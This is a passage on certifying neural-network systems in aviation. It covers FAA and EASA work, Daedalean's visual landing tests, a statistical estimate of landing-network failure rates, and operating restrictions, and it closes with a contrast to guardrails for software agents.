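Public examples of how to comply come largely from research. In 2022, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a report on a project that included flight tests of Daedalean's visual landing system. According to Daedalean, one goal was to evaluate whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026) proposes a certification process for models that predict numerical values, intended to meet EASA's requirements. Both projects show how an applicant might demonstrate compliance, but neither is an approval of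 a neural network for routine flight.

EASA began to turn its guidance into regulation in November 2025, when it published NPA 2025-07, a draft for public consultation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the draft covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. It expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety.

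Aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures is demanding, at one in a billion flight hours. Suppose a landing network identifies the runway correctly on 3,000 independent test approaches. We can then be 95% confident that it fails on at most about 1 approach in 1,000. If the pilot overlooks 1 in 1,000 of the network's errors, a dangerous error goes uncorrected on at most about one approach in a million. Even this figure assumes that the pilot is no more likely to err when the network does, and fog could easily confuse both.

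Engineers can reduce the risk further by restricting the system to listed runways and clear weather, and by giving control back to the pilot in all other conditions. These restrictions also make it more plausible that real flights will resemble the tests. A guardrail for a software agent is much harder to restrict this way, because nobody can list all the commands it will have to check, and an attacker may choose some of them.
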